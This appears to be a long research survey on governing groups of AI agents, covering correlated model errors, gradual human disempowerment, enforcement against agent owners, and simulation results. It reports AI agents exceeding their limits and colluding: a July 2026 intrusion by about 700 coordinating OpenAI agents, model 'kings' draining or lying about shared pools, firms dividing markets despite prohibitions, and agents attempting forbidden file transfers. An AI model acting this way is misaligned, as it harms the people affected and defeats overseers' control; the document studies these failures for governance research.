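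Using different companies' models may not solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. By the same formula, three such forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones. That overstates the problem, because even forecasters who work independently will all be wrong in the same direction when something happens that no sensible forecaster expected.

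*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns more generally that estimates of monoculture can fall almost to zero when the analyst changes the baseline. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, with 5 of those mistakes in common. If every question were equally hard, we would expect only 1 shared mistake by chance, so the models look very alike. But if 20 of the questions are hard, and each model gets half of those wrong and all the easy ones right, we would expect all 5 shared mistakes by chance.

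Someone relying on the models suffers the same 5 shared mistakes under either baseline, but the baseline matters for choosing a remedy. Buying a different model helps if the first two share a quirk, but probably not if the questions are just hard.

### Five checkers with one blind spot

Suppose a marketplace has five AI checkers inspect every contract for faults, and each misses 10% of them. If the checkers fail independently, all five miss one fault in 100,000 (0.1⁵). Now suppose each still misses 10%, but a flaw in their shared model blinds all five to the same 5% of faults. Testing any one checker would give the same result as before.

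| Checkers | All miss a fault, if independent | All miss a fault, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% |

With the blind spot, five checkers miss about 5,000 times as many faults as the independent calculation predicts, and adding five more barely reduces that number. The marketplace would do better to replace one checker with another that has different blind spots, even if it is less accurate. A person who caught only half the faults that the models all miss would cut the share of faults missed to 2.5%.

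The same problem arises in hiring. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates a labour market in which firms screen applicants with either the same language model or different ones. If ten firms each wrongly reject a fifth of good applicants, and do so independently, almost no good applicant is rejected by all ten. If all ten use one model in the same way, they all reject the same fifth, who can't get an interview anywhere and can be shut out of the profession.

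Törnberg recommends recording which model each agent runs on, so that people can at least tell when agreement between agents is weak evidence because they run on the same model. These records also matter to the case for several authorities, which depends on one noticing what another misses. If the authorities all use the same model, they could share a blind spot. This doesn't favour a sovereign system, because there would be no other authority to notice what it misses.

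Agents can also lose their independence by influencing one another while they work. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents run by OpenAI coordinated without permission, and about 700 of them joined the intrusion (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had a single owner, so the incident doesn't count specifically against either central control or shared rules.

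### What if everything works and people still lose?

Even if prices are competitive, the checkers differ and no market crashes, people could still lose control, according to *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In one of his stories, firms hand their management to AI because it is cheaper and faster. These firms trade more and more with each other, and their business becomes too complicated for owners or regulators to follow. Because profits are rising, they see little reason to interfere. The firms slowly use up things that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water, and a firm that held back would lose business to the others. Critch therefore thinks the danger lies in the process, which would continue whichever agents took part.

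*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and co-authors, 2025) makes the related argument that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens, even if every institution keeps running smoothly. Losing influence over one institution can also weaken people's influence over another, since firms that no longer need workers may lobby governments that no longer need workers' taxes.

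An invented example shows how quietly this could happen. Suppose taxes on people's work supply 80% of a government's revenue and taxes on AI-run business supply the rest. If revenue from work stays the same and revenue from AI-run business grows by 20% a year, the workers' share falls to 39% after ten years and 9% after twenty. Workers would still have their votes and pay as much tax as before, but a general strike that would once have cut off 80% of the government's revenue would now cut off only about 9%.

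One reply is that such stories assume alignment has already failed. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, took roughly this view of Critch's. If each owner had a well-aligned AI adviser, it would warn them that the water was running out and help them agree to stop. But a warning doesn't remove a collective action problem. The fishers of Mawelle, for example, knew they had too many nets. Good advisers might make an agreement easier to reach, but someone would still have to enforce it.

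Another reply is that people can keep their influence without working, through votes and ownership. They could own shares in AI-run firms, or vote to tax those firms and share out the money. Oil states show this is possible but not automatic. Norway's government earns a lot from oil and still answers to its voters, while several other oil-rich governments are barely accountable to anyone. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that people should settle who owns and controls the machines while governments still depend on people.

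Direct evidence for gradual disempowerment is thin because the process would take decades. The closest evidence comes from Chassang's simulated farms, where the share of beer that reached people shrank even though no agent renounced its principles. But the simulation left out voters, taxes and courts, which might prevent such a decline.

People often take the argument as a reason to prefer a single aligned system, which could stop the race between firms. But a sovereign AI would need workers and taxpayers even less than competing firms would, so people's influence would depend entirely on its goals. Institutions have a similar weakness if their designers measure only how smoothly they run. Baronchelli instead asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the power to remedy the harm.

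## Who can enforce rules on AI agents?

Anyone who tries to remedy such a harm needs a threat that the agents' owners will take seriously. A penalty deters a self-interested rule-breaker if

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from breaking the rule

Here the penalty is everything the rule-breaker loses on detection, including any profit it has to give back.

Suppose an agent that sells data can gain 10 by faking a batch, and buyers detect one fake in five. The penalty must then be at least 50 to deter faking. But if the owner can abandon the agent's identity and lose only a deposit of 20, penalties on that identity can't take more than 20 from the owner, and buyers would have to detect at least half of the fakes. If they still detect only one in five, the owner can expect to sell five fakes by the time one is detected, gaining 50 and losing the deposit of 20.

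A one-in-five chance of legal action is realistic for some human crimes. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites figures from New South Wales, where legal action begins within 90 days for about 21% of thefts from a person and 30% of non-domestic assaults. Logs should make many breaches by software easier to detect than a street theft.

Very large penalties can hurt honest agents, because monitors make mistakes. If the monitor also penalises 1% of honest sales, honesty is the better strategy only when (20% − 1%) × penalty is at least 10. The penalty must then rise to about 53, and an honest agent loses about half a unit per sale to false alarms. Improving detection is often safer than raising penalties. Research on human crime, which Hyland-Wood et al. also cite, finds that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

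### A good name can be worth stealing with

A bad reputation is also a penalty, and it takes little effort to impose because customers only have to go elsewhere. But it has little effect if the owner can easily replace the agent's name, just as copied agents could escape exclusion from a commons.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, add that a good reputation also increases the temptation to cheat. In their model, an agent with a high rating and a long record to support it attracts more business, which brings in more fees but also gives the agent more of other people's money to steal.

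An agent that handles $1,000 of customers' money a week and charges 5% earns $50 a week. If it steals 60% of the money one week, it makes $600, which is $550 more than it would have earned. That difference equals eleven weeks of fees, so theft is profitable if the agent's owner can build an equally trusted identity in less than eleven weeks, even if the new identity earns nothing until then. An owner who already has other trusted identities may not have to wait at all.

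A deposit can change this. If the agent forfeits it after every theft, a deposit of $551 removes the immediate gain from stealing. If tying up money costs 0.2% a week, that deposit costs an honest owner about $1.10 a week. But if customers can prove only one theft in five, the deposit must be about $2,800, nearly three times the money the agent handles. An established firm could afford that more easily than a newcomer, so a market that relies on deposits may have fewer competitors.

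### Who pays to punish?

Everyone in a group benefits when somebody punishes a cheat, but the punisher bears the burden. A selfish member would leave the job to the others, so punishment is itself a collective action problem.

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people would penalise others at their own expense. In groups of four, 112 students played a game in which they could contribute to a shared pot from the 20 tokens they each received per round. Each group played ten rounds in which members could penalise one another and ten in which they couldn't. Each penalty point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for the round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points against the same person cost 30.

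The experimenters hid everyone's identity, so nobody could build a reputation. In some sessions they also reshuffled the groups every round, which meant punishers would almost never meet their targets again.

| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Groups reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Groups that stayed together | 7.5 | 17.0 |

In the last round with penalties, 82.5% of the players in stable groups contributed everything. If all the players had been selfish, and had known that the others were too, nobody would have punished and nobody would have contributed. Players who fell furthest below the others' average lost the most. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free-riders.

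Firms can't assume that their agents will have anything like that anger, and an agent told to save its owner money has a reason not to punish. Peer punishment doesn't always work among people either. In Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's laboratory commons, players who could fine one another but not talk lost their gains to fees and fines.

People sometimes punish those who cooperate. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. The groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. In some cities, players punished free-riders about as harshly as they punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had.

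| City | Average contribution without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Penalties made no significant difference to contributions in five of the 16 cities. Revenge is a likely reason, since players who had just lost tokens became more likely to punish generous contributors, who were the most likely to have punished them. A firm whose agent has received a complaint could retaliate in the same way, by filing complaints against the agents of whoever it suspects.

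Players punished cooperators more in countries where the rule of law was weak or where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging. Herrmann and his co-authors conclude that informal penalties probably work best alongside good courts, and are a poor substitute for them. A comparison of 16 groups of students can't establish that courts cause the difference, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on peers to enforce rules where no court can reach, as many agents on the open internet would have to.

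### Would anyone choose to be policed?

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) had 84 people choose, at the start of each of 30 rounds, between a group whose members could penalise and reward one another and a group with no such powers. About a third chose the group with penalties at first, but more than nine in ten did by the end. By then its members were giving nearly everything they had to the group, while contributions in the other group had collapsed.

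So the freedom to leave can favour stricter rules, despite the common fear of a race to the bottom. Players moved because the benefits of cooperation went only to members of the group they joined. Firms might likewise move their agents to a marketplace that punishes fraud, because fraud would cost them money, but they have less reason to join one that punishes harm to outsiders.

People will also let others punish on their behalf. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), ordinary peer punishment failed to overcome free-riding. But when players could transfer their power to punish, cooperative players who didn't want to punish gave that power to others who did, and the players kept cooperating.

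How an enforcer is chosen also affects how people respond to penalties. In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (Baldassarri and Grossman, 2011), 1,543 Ugandan farmers played a contribution game in which a single monitor could penalise the others. Some groups elected their monitor and others got one by lottery. The farmers responded more to elected monitors, although both kinds had the same powers. *Strike one hundred to educate one*, a study of collective punishment, summarises wider evidence that penalties from peers have generally worked better than penalties from a central authority, but that an authority elected by the group can do better than peers.

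How enforcers are paid can affect whether their penalties work. The review *Punishment* describes an experiment in Liberia in which leaders' penalties increased cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee, and not if they profited from punishing. This complicates the design of a market for AI auditors. Paying auditors a share of each fine, as many small communities pay their monitors, would encourage them to look harder, but it would also give them a reason to report violations that didn't happen.

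A single punisher also doesn't help much when information is poor. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* reports that giving one player all the power to punish stopped the punishment of cooperators but didn't increase cooperation. An overseer may have the same trouble if it often can't tell whether an AI agent cheated or made an honest mistake.

### Which AI did it?

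Punishment in these games usually relies on a record of what each player did. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a story in which nobody has such a record. A homeowner lets an AI agent speed up the internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's model, several cheap open models and an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The agents that ran on the cheap models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the link to the contractor.

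Arbel and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification links each action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identification picks out the AI agent itself as something with stable goals that a penalty could frustrate. They think the law will need both, because owners won't always be able to foresee or control what their agents do.

One proposed solution is an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued. The agents in charge would need its money to buy computing time, so they would have a reason to obey the law and to give power only to other agents they trusted. The argument holds even if AI agents feel nothing, as long as they act to achieve their goals.

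Penalties work only if AI agents adjust when they lose something, and early evidence is discouraging. In a town simulated by Hyland-Wood and his co-authors, penalties did not change the main offender's behaviour, though the agent's prompts had set it up to offend.

Other proposals expect less of the agent. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for a knowledge base that AI agents maintain, assumes that an agent with no memory may not learn from a penalty. Limiting how often the agent can post contains the damage even if it doesn't learn. The agent's operator, who can remember, is responsible for checking its standing.

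Penalties on models, unlike penalties on owners, require deciding what counts as the same agent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a developer who responds to sanctions on "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1", with 1% of its parameters changed. Nobody has agreed how large a change makes a new model. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests permanent records of who created each agent, and identities that owners can't sell, since a market in clean identities would mostly serve people evading sanctions. It leaves open whether an operator under sanction should be able to create new agents.

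### What can enforcers do in late 2026?

Several kinds of agent identity already exist. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, provides public registries for agents' identities, reviews of their work, and technical proofs about how they run. Gatta and his co-authors point out that the identity belongs to a cryptographic key. The identity can show that the same key signed two messages, but not who owns the key. A new key also costs very little.

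ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, adds some enforcement. A client places the payment for a job in escrow, and an evaluator decides whether the money goes to the agent or back to the client. No court has to act, because neither party holds the money. But the arrangement relies on an honest evaluator. And if an agent does more harm than the job was worth, it loses only its fee.

These registries are far from universal. In September 2026, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a Cooperative AI Foundation memo that followed a workshop with the Brookings Institution, still called for standardised agent IDs and model registries, along with liability rules and insurance.

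Card networks are in a stronger position because most shops want to accept cards. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, an approved agent signs its request to a shop with a cryptographic key, and the shop checks the signature before it trades. Mastercard also registers agents that pay through its network. Either company can refuse to serve an agent that causes trouble, but the agent's owner could still pay another way, such as through x402, a protocol that lets software buy data and services with digital currency.

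The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025, oversees common technical standards. They include the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created to connect AI models to tools and data. Software can reject a request that doesn't follow the protocol. But an agent can follow the protocol while committing fraud, and the foundation has no power to fine the agent's owner.

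Online platforms can ban agents. In February 2026 eBay began to prohibit AI agents that place orders without human review, unless it has given permission. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a shopping agent that, Amazon said, disguised itself as a person using an ordinary browser. A ban applies even to owners who never agreed to register their agents, but the platform has to recognise an agent first and may need a court to keep it out.

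Courts can make owners pay for harm their agents cause. Baronchelli quotes Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that when a representative makes an agreement within his authority, he "bindeth thereby the author", meaning the person he represents. Modern law often takes the same approach to software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, recognises contracts between two parties' electronic agents even if no person reviewed them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

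Software makers can be liable too. A new European Union directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people won't have to prove that the maker was careless, but they must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

Liability deters an agent's owner only up to the amount the owner can pay. If a firm could gain $5 million from using agents recklessly, and victims could prove their case one time in five, the penalty would have to be $25 million to offset the expected gain. A firm worth $2 million could not pay that. Requiring firms to carry insurance would help to pay victims, and insurers could refuse to cover careless firms, but some authority would have to impose that requirement.

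Governments can also act before anyone sues. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU. It can demand information, test models, restrict their sale, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers against large developers, including foreign ones, but they do little against an unknown person who runs a downloaded model on rented computers abroad.

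| Enforcer | Main penalty | Does it bind owners who don't volunteer? |
|---|---|---|
| Blockchain registry | A bad record | No, because they can start again with a new key |
| Escrow or deposit | Loss of the money held | No, they can trade elsewhere |
| Card network | Refusal of payments | Only if they need to pay or receive money by card |
| Technical protocol | A rejected request | Only if they need the connection, and it doesn't stop fraud |
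| Online platform | Exclusion | Yes, on its own site, if it can recognise the agent |
| Court | Damages or an order to stop | Yes, if the victim can find them and they can pay |
| EU AI Act | Fines and limits on sale | Yes for model providers in the EU market, but hardly for anonymous users abroad |

Owners who expect to behave well are the most likely to volunteer. Much of the guidance for firms also assumes they will cooperate. Reid and colleagues, for instance, deliberately exclude cases where an agent's principal breaks the rules it agreed to.

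### Does enforcement always lean on a state?

Sceptics of private rule-making object that every one of these systems depends on a state in the end. Arbel and his co-authors would largely agree. They expect many businesses to want registered agents as trading partners, but they give four reasons why demand won't be enough:

- A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, so couldn't have insisted on seeing its registration.
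- An agent can present false credentials.
- Some customers want anonymity as much as the agent's owner does, for example when they buy illegal goods.
- Others would rather not check, because checking costs money and they can't be blamed for what they didn't know.

They would therefore require agents that take significant actions in public to register, and require businesses to check the registration. The registry could show the limits of an agent's authority, such as permission to spend up to $10,000. As with a credit card, the seller wouldn't normally learn who the agent's owner was, but investigators could find out through legal process.

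An owner could still try to run an unregistered agent. Arbel and his co-authors expect such agents to struggle because they couldn't hold property or easily buy computing time. That is plausible for agents run by a small business trying to avoid the rules, but less convincing for agents that steal computing time or earn digital currency, which are the ones people most need to control.

Some enforcement works with little help from a state. Arbel and his co-authors compare their registry to the certificates that web browsers use to check billions of connections a day. Private companies issue many of those certificates, and browser makers decide which issuers to trust. A website with a bad certificate loses visitors immediately, without anyone having to sue. But a valid certificate only shows that the visitor has reached the right site, and a fraudster can have one too.

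Certificates and escrow both work because the enforcer already controls access or money that the offender wants. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes extending this to ordinary trade. Once someone has verified a breach, each trading partner would reduce the offending agent's privileges in proportion to the breach and restore them after the agent put things right. Punishing an agent would then be little more of a burden than being cautious with it. Yet Chassang's simulated farmers had the same power to refuse a partner and gradually stopped using it. *Law at the Speed of AI* also links each agent to a legal person, so it still relies on the state.

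The objection is therefore mostly right when the possible harm exceeds the value of the owner's property that a private enforcer holds. Someone must then be able to take the owner's other property or stop the owner by force. That doesn't make a sovereign system necessary, because a court can enforce a marketplace's contracts without writing its rules, and other courts and the legislature limit what that court can do. The original definition of polycentric governance also allowed for central mechanisms that settle conflicts.

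Rules are harder to enforce when an agent's owner is in a country whose government won't cooperate. Arbel et al. suggest that countries recognise one another's registered AI companies, as they do ordinary ones, though they admit that agreement would be slow. Until then, the government of a large market can bar unregistered foreign agents, much as it can bar unsafe goods. This protects customers when they trade, but doesn't stop an agent from breaking into their computers from abroad.

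### A few platforms and nobody between them

Baronchelli expects enforcement to develop unevenly. He forecast in November 2026 that a few platforms would govern their own agents tightly, and that nobody would be able to settle disputes between them.

A platform already controls its users' accounts, logs and payments, so it can easily punish them. It gains directly when its own users trust one another, but gets only part of the benefit from a tribunal it shares with rivals. Hospitals stayed out of the national kidney exchanges for a similar reason.

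Both halves of the forecast may be too strong, though. *The Networked Leviathan*, a book on how internet companies govern their users, argues that Facebook, Google and Amazon have often failed to prevent fraud and violence, partly because their user bases are too complex for them to govern and partly because of their own incentives. Platforms should find it easier to control agents that run on their own computers, since they can see every action and stop an agent at once. But their incentives would still be a problem, because a platform that earns a commission on each sale has less reason to remove a dishonest agent that sells a lot.

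A platform may also favour its own side. In the simulated town, a central host prevented crime while it was honest. When its organisation cheated, the host upheld all 55 of that organisation's false reports against innocent agents. The researchers programmed the host to cheat, so the result doesn't show how often real platforms would. Two of the three researchers also designed the decentralised system that they were comparing with the host.

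Some institutions for settling disputes between platforms already exist. Large companies can sue each other. Card networks have long run procedures for reversing disputed payments, in which the shop's bank and the customer's bank accept a decision that neither controls. The networks could extend these procedures to purchases by agents, at least where the dispute is about money.

Enforcement is weakest for small losses that involve no card payment. Suppose a traveller's agent on one platform uses hotel credit to book a room through the hotel's agent on another. The hotel's agent records the booking as non-refundable, but the traveller's agent records it as refundable. Each platform relies on its own log, and a lawyer would cost far more than the $40 in dispute. If this happens to a million travellers, they lose $40 million in total, but none has a claim worth bringing alone.

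Baronchelli prefers an arrangement like the one in financial markets, where different institutions hold different powers. To help the travellers, one of those institutions would need the power to demand both platforms' logs and to decide many similar claims together. Neither platform can give an institution that power over the other platform.

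## What have experiments with groups of AI agents found?

By changing a few lines of code, an experimenter can give a simulated agent the power to overrule the others or fine those that break a rule, then put the same agents in the same position without that power. Historians can rarely make such a clean comparison. But the simulated societies are tiny, and what happens in them depends heavily on which models and instructions the experimenter chooses.

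### Can agents share a lake?

In GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, language-model agents share a renewable resource such as a fishery, which collapses if they take too much. According to Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, mostly because the others couldn't reason about the long-term effects of what they took.

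Newer models seem to do better. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in GovSim-SelfGovern, an extended version of the game. Five agents fish from a lake that holds 100 units of fish. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to that limit, so they can safely take 50 per round. Each agent needs seven to live. When the agents had no power to make rules, at least one survived all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs. All five avoided starvation in only 52.5%, even though the lake could have fed everyone with 15 units to spare each round. Rehm didn't rerun the 2024 models, so the comparison with them is loose.

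In Borah's own simulation, with four equal agents, five of the six models in the main results always lasted all 12 rounds. That game is easier, though, because an agent earns only 25 cents more by taking $3 from the shared $120 pool than by leaving it there. An agent that takes the $3 earns $1. If it leaves the $3 in the pool, every agent earns 75 cents.

### When agents write the laws

Rehm then gave the agents a legislature. After each catch, they discussed the lake, and any agent could propose a law written as a short computer program. A law could cap catches, fine overfishing, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the group. A checking program tested each proposal and previewed its effects for the voters. If a majority approved, the law ran automatically in every later round.

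Rehm compared groups with and without this power in three lakes. A run counted as a success if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the group had voted someone out.

| Lake | Safe catch per round by the end | Needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

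Self-rule raised success by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful. Each success rate is based on 40 runs, so the gain is nine runs. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time in a single comparison. Rehm made six, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21%, so the benefit is plausible but far from certain.

Under fatal scarcity, laws saved one group in 40. The lake could still have fed four agents, and the agents knew it, since they often proposed laws to remove members, but they rarely passed them. Across all three lakes, 35.4% of proposed catch limits became law, compared with 1.6% of removal laws whose preview named a victim. Many of the removal laws were also badly drafted. In the fatal lake, 91 of the 118 that named victims would have removed at least two agents, often including the agent that wrote the law.

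Rehm replayed the same removal law with small changes to find out what voters objected to. It won 8.3% of votes when the preview named an agent who would be removed immediately, and 54.7% when the removal would come later and the preview named nobody. Buchanan and Tullock would have expected something like this, because people find it easier to accept a harsh rule before they know whom it will hurt. That uncertainty explains only part of the difference, however. In a follow-up, an immediate removal that named nobody still won only 15% of votes, so the delay seems to have mattered more. Most voters understood the delayed law, judging by their reasons, which mentioned the removal in two-thirds of cases among those who saw its summary.

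Two other changes each raised success in the fatal lake to 27.5%. The first gave the group a treasury of 100 units at the start, enough to cover the final shortfall of seven units a round for 14 rounds. Ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with a treasury shared it out and kept all five members, avoiding the removals that other groups kept voting down. The second change let the models reason at length before they acted, and all eleven groups that succeeded with it did so by removing members.

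### What does a king do with the pool?

Rehm also tested a dictator, an agent that could enact laws without a vote. Every removal law then passed, but success rose only to 15%, and the difference from majority rule could be due to chance. The dictators passed slightly fewer laws than the voting groups, which may have limited their success as much as one-agent rule itself. Nobody tested a dictator that reasoned at length.

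Borah's simulation gives one agent more power over the resource itself. It adapts a 2011 experiment in which James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker had 280 people play in groups of four. Agents take money from a shared pool, and whatever remains doubles each round, up to $120. In the equal game, each agent can take up to $30 a round. A "boss" has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also moves last and may take everything that is left. In the harshest version, the king tells the others how large the pool is and can lie about it.

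The table gives the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, out of five runs for each model and game.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

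Across the eleven models Borah tested, survival fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. Newer models were not reliably safer as kings. When the king couldn't lie, GPT-5 never preserved the pool, although the older GPT-4o always did.

Greed alone does not explain this, because a greedy king would have earned more by holding back. Suppose the three subjects each take $15, a fair share of what the pool can sustain. A king who seizes the remaining $75 in the first round earns $25 and ends the game. A king who also takes $15 earns $20 a round, or $240 over 12 rounds. A selfish king with any patience would therefore wait until the last round to take everything. In the runs that Borah shows in detail, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little early on and a large share only at the end. The GPT-4o mini kings took about 96% of what the subjects had left in the pool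 in the first round.

The models could do this arithmetic. In a separate quiz, each of the six chose the sustainable strategy over immediate seizure at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o mini picked a sustainable catch in every question of another quiz, but then destroyed the pool as king. Testing what a model knows is therefore a poor way to predict how it will use power.

These results are evidence against giving one agent unchecked access to a shared resource. They are weaker evidence about central government, because Borah's kings could take from the pool but could not protect it by limiting what others took, as a ruler with the power to set quotas could.

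### Models that prefer rewards to penalties

People in the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach gradually moved to the group whose members could penalise one another. *Corrupted by Reasoning* gives language models a similar choice. Seven agents running on the same model play 15 rounds. In each round, they choose a group with sanctions or one without, and decide how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to their group's pot. Agents in the group with sanctions receive another 20 tokens, which they can keep or spend on penalising or rewarding the others. Each token spent on a penalty takes three from its target, and each token spent on a reward adds one.

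| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Penalties for each reward | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The o1 and o3-mini models, which reason at length before answering, contributed less than the conventional models. o1-mini's explanations were close to the textbook argument for free-riding, that contributing nothing in a group without sanctions would maximise its own payoff. The o1-mini agents ended up with slightly less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed or spent anything on sanctions.

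All the models gave out more rewards than penalties, whereas people did the opposite. A reward only moves tokens from one player to another, but each token spent on a penalty takes four from the group, one from the punisher and three from the target. That explains how Llama's agents could contribute far more than GPT-4o's and still earn less. Their contributions alone would have brought them about 51 tokens a round, but their penalties, though rare, wiped out more than four of those. Rewards can't, however, make an agent worse off for breaking a rule, which is necessary in a market when a seller profits from fraud.

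The researchers ran these games in early 2025 with models that are now old. The title is also an overstatement if it means that reasoning always harms cooperation. Extended reasoning raised survival in Rehm's fatal lake, though it did so by helping groups agree on whom to remove.

### Is a written rule enough?

Many firms govern their agents by writing rules into the instructions. Two experiments give opposite answers about whether this works.

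Pierucci and colleagues tested their governance graph in a simulated market with two firms and two products. Each firm decides how much of each product to make. One firm makes the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. If the firms split the products between them, neither faces competition and both can charge more. The researchers ran 90 markets under each of three regimes, using three models in matching and mixed pairs.

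In the first regime, the firms had no rule against collusion. In the second, their instructions prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output. In the third, a program monitored production figures and changed offenders' standing in the graph. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%, and a firm that kept offending could be suspended from the market for several rounds. Across the 90 markets, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

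*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes a study called POLIS, in which an agent at one organisation holds a confidential file that needs specialist work. Sending the file to an outside specialist without permission earns 10 points but breaks the owner's rule. If the agent asks for and gets approval, using the outsider is legitimate and earns 9 points. Using the inside specialist earns between 2 and 10 points, depending on the scenario. Four models each ran 96 scenarios, giving 384 episodes per regime.

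| Outcome | No rule | Written rule | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion in the market | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Forbidden transfers of the file | 12.0% | 7.0% if brief, 0% if detailed | 0% |

In the market, the small improvement from the written prohibition could easily be due to chance, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more with the prohibition than without it. In the file task, 46 of the 384 episodes without a rule ended in a violation, and none did with the detailed rule. (A true rate of up to about 1% could still produce no violations in 384 episodes.) There were also no violations with the enforced rule, but the agents attempted a forbidden action in 51 episodes. The guard program blocked every attempt, and in 44 of those episodes the agent went on to finish the job legitimately.

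The instructions probably explain much of the disagreement. The market agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit, and even the text that prohibited collusion included an instruction to choose the quantities that would maximise their own firm's profit. By obeying the prohibition, they could lose a large part of their income. In the file task, an agent could comply by giving up a single point. Huang and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, since unenforced contracts worked well for agents with default behaviour but not for selfish ones.

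The detailed POLIS rule is also clearer than the market rule, because it forbids one recognisable act and specifies an alternative. The market rule forbids a pattern that develops over many rounds and depends on what the other firm does, and it isn't obvious where that pattern starts. With the demand used in the study that Pierucci and colleagues set out to replicate, two firms competing normally would still specialise to some extent, and the cheaper producer of each product would make about 64% of it. An honest agent would therefore have trouble telling when it had broken the rule.

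Finally, only one agent makes decisions in each file episode, so there is no violation if it obeys. When a firm stops dividing the market, its rival may carry on. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is a guess. Still, a firm could reasonably rely on a clear written rule when its agent has an easy legitimate alternative, but should not rely on one when it has also told the agent to make as much money as possible.

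Enforcement in the market may also have helped customers much less than the fall from 50% to 5.6% suggests. The monitoring program checked for concentration and specialisation, which are also the study's main measures of success, and it sent firms notices to diversify. A firm could avoid fines by making some of both products while still keeping total output low. The firms' combined profits fell by 16%, but the fines may account for part of that.

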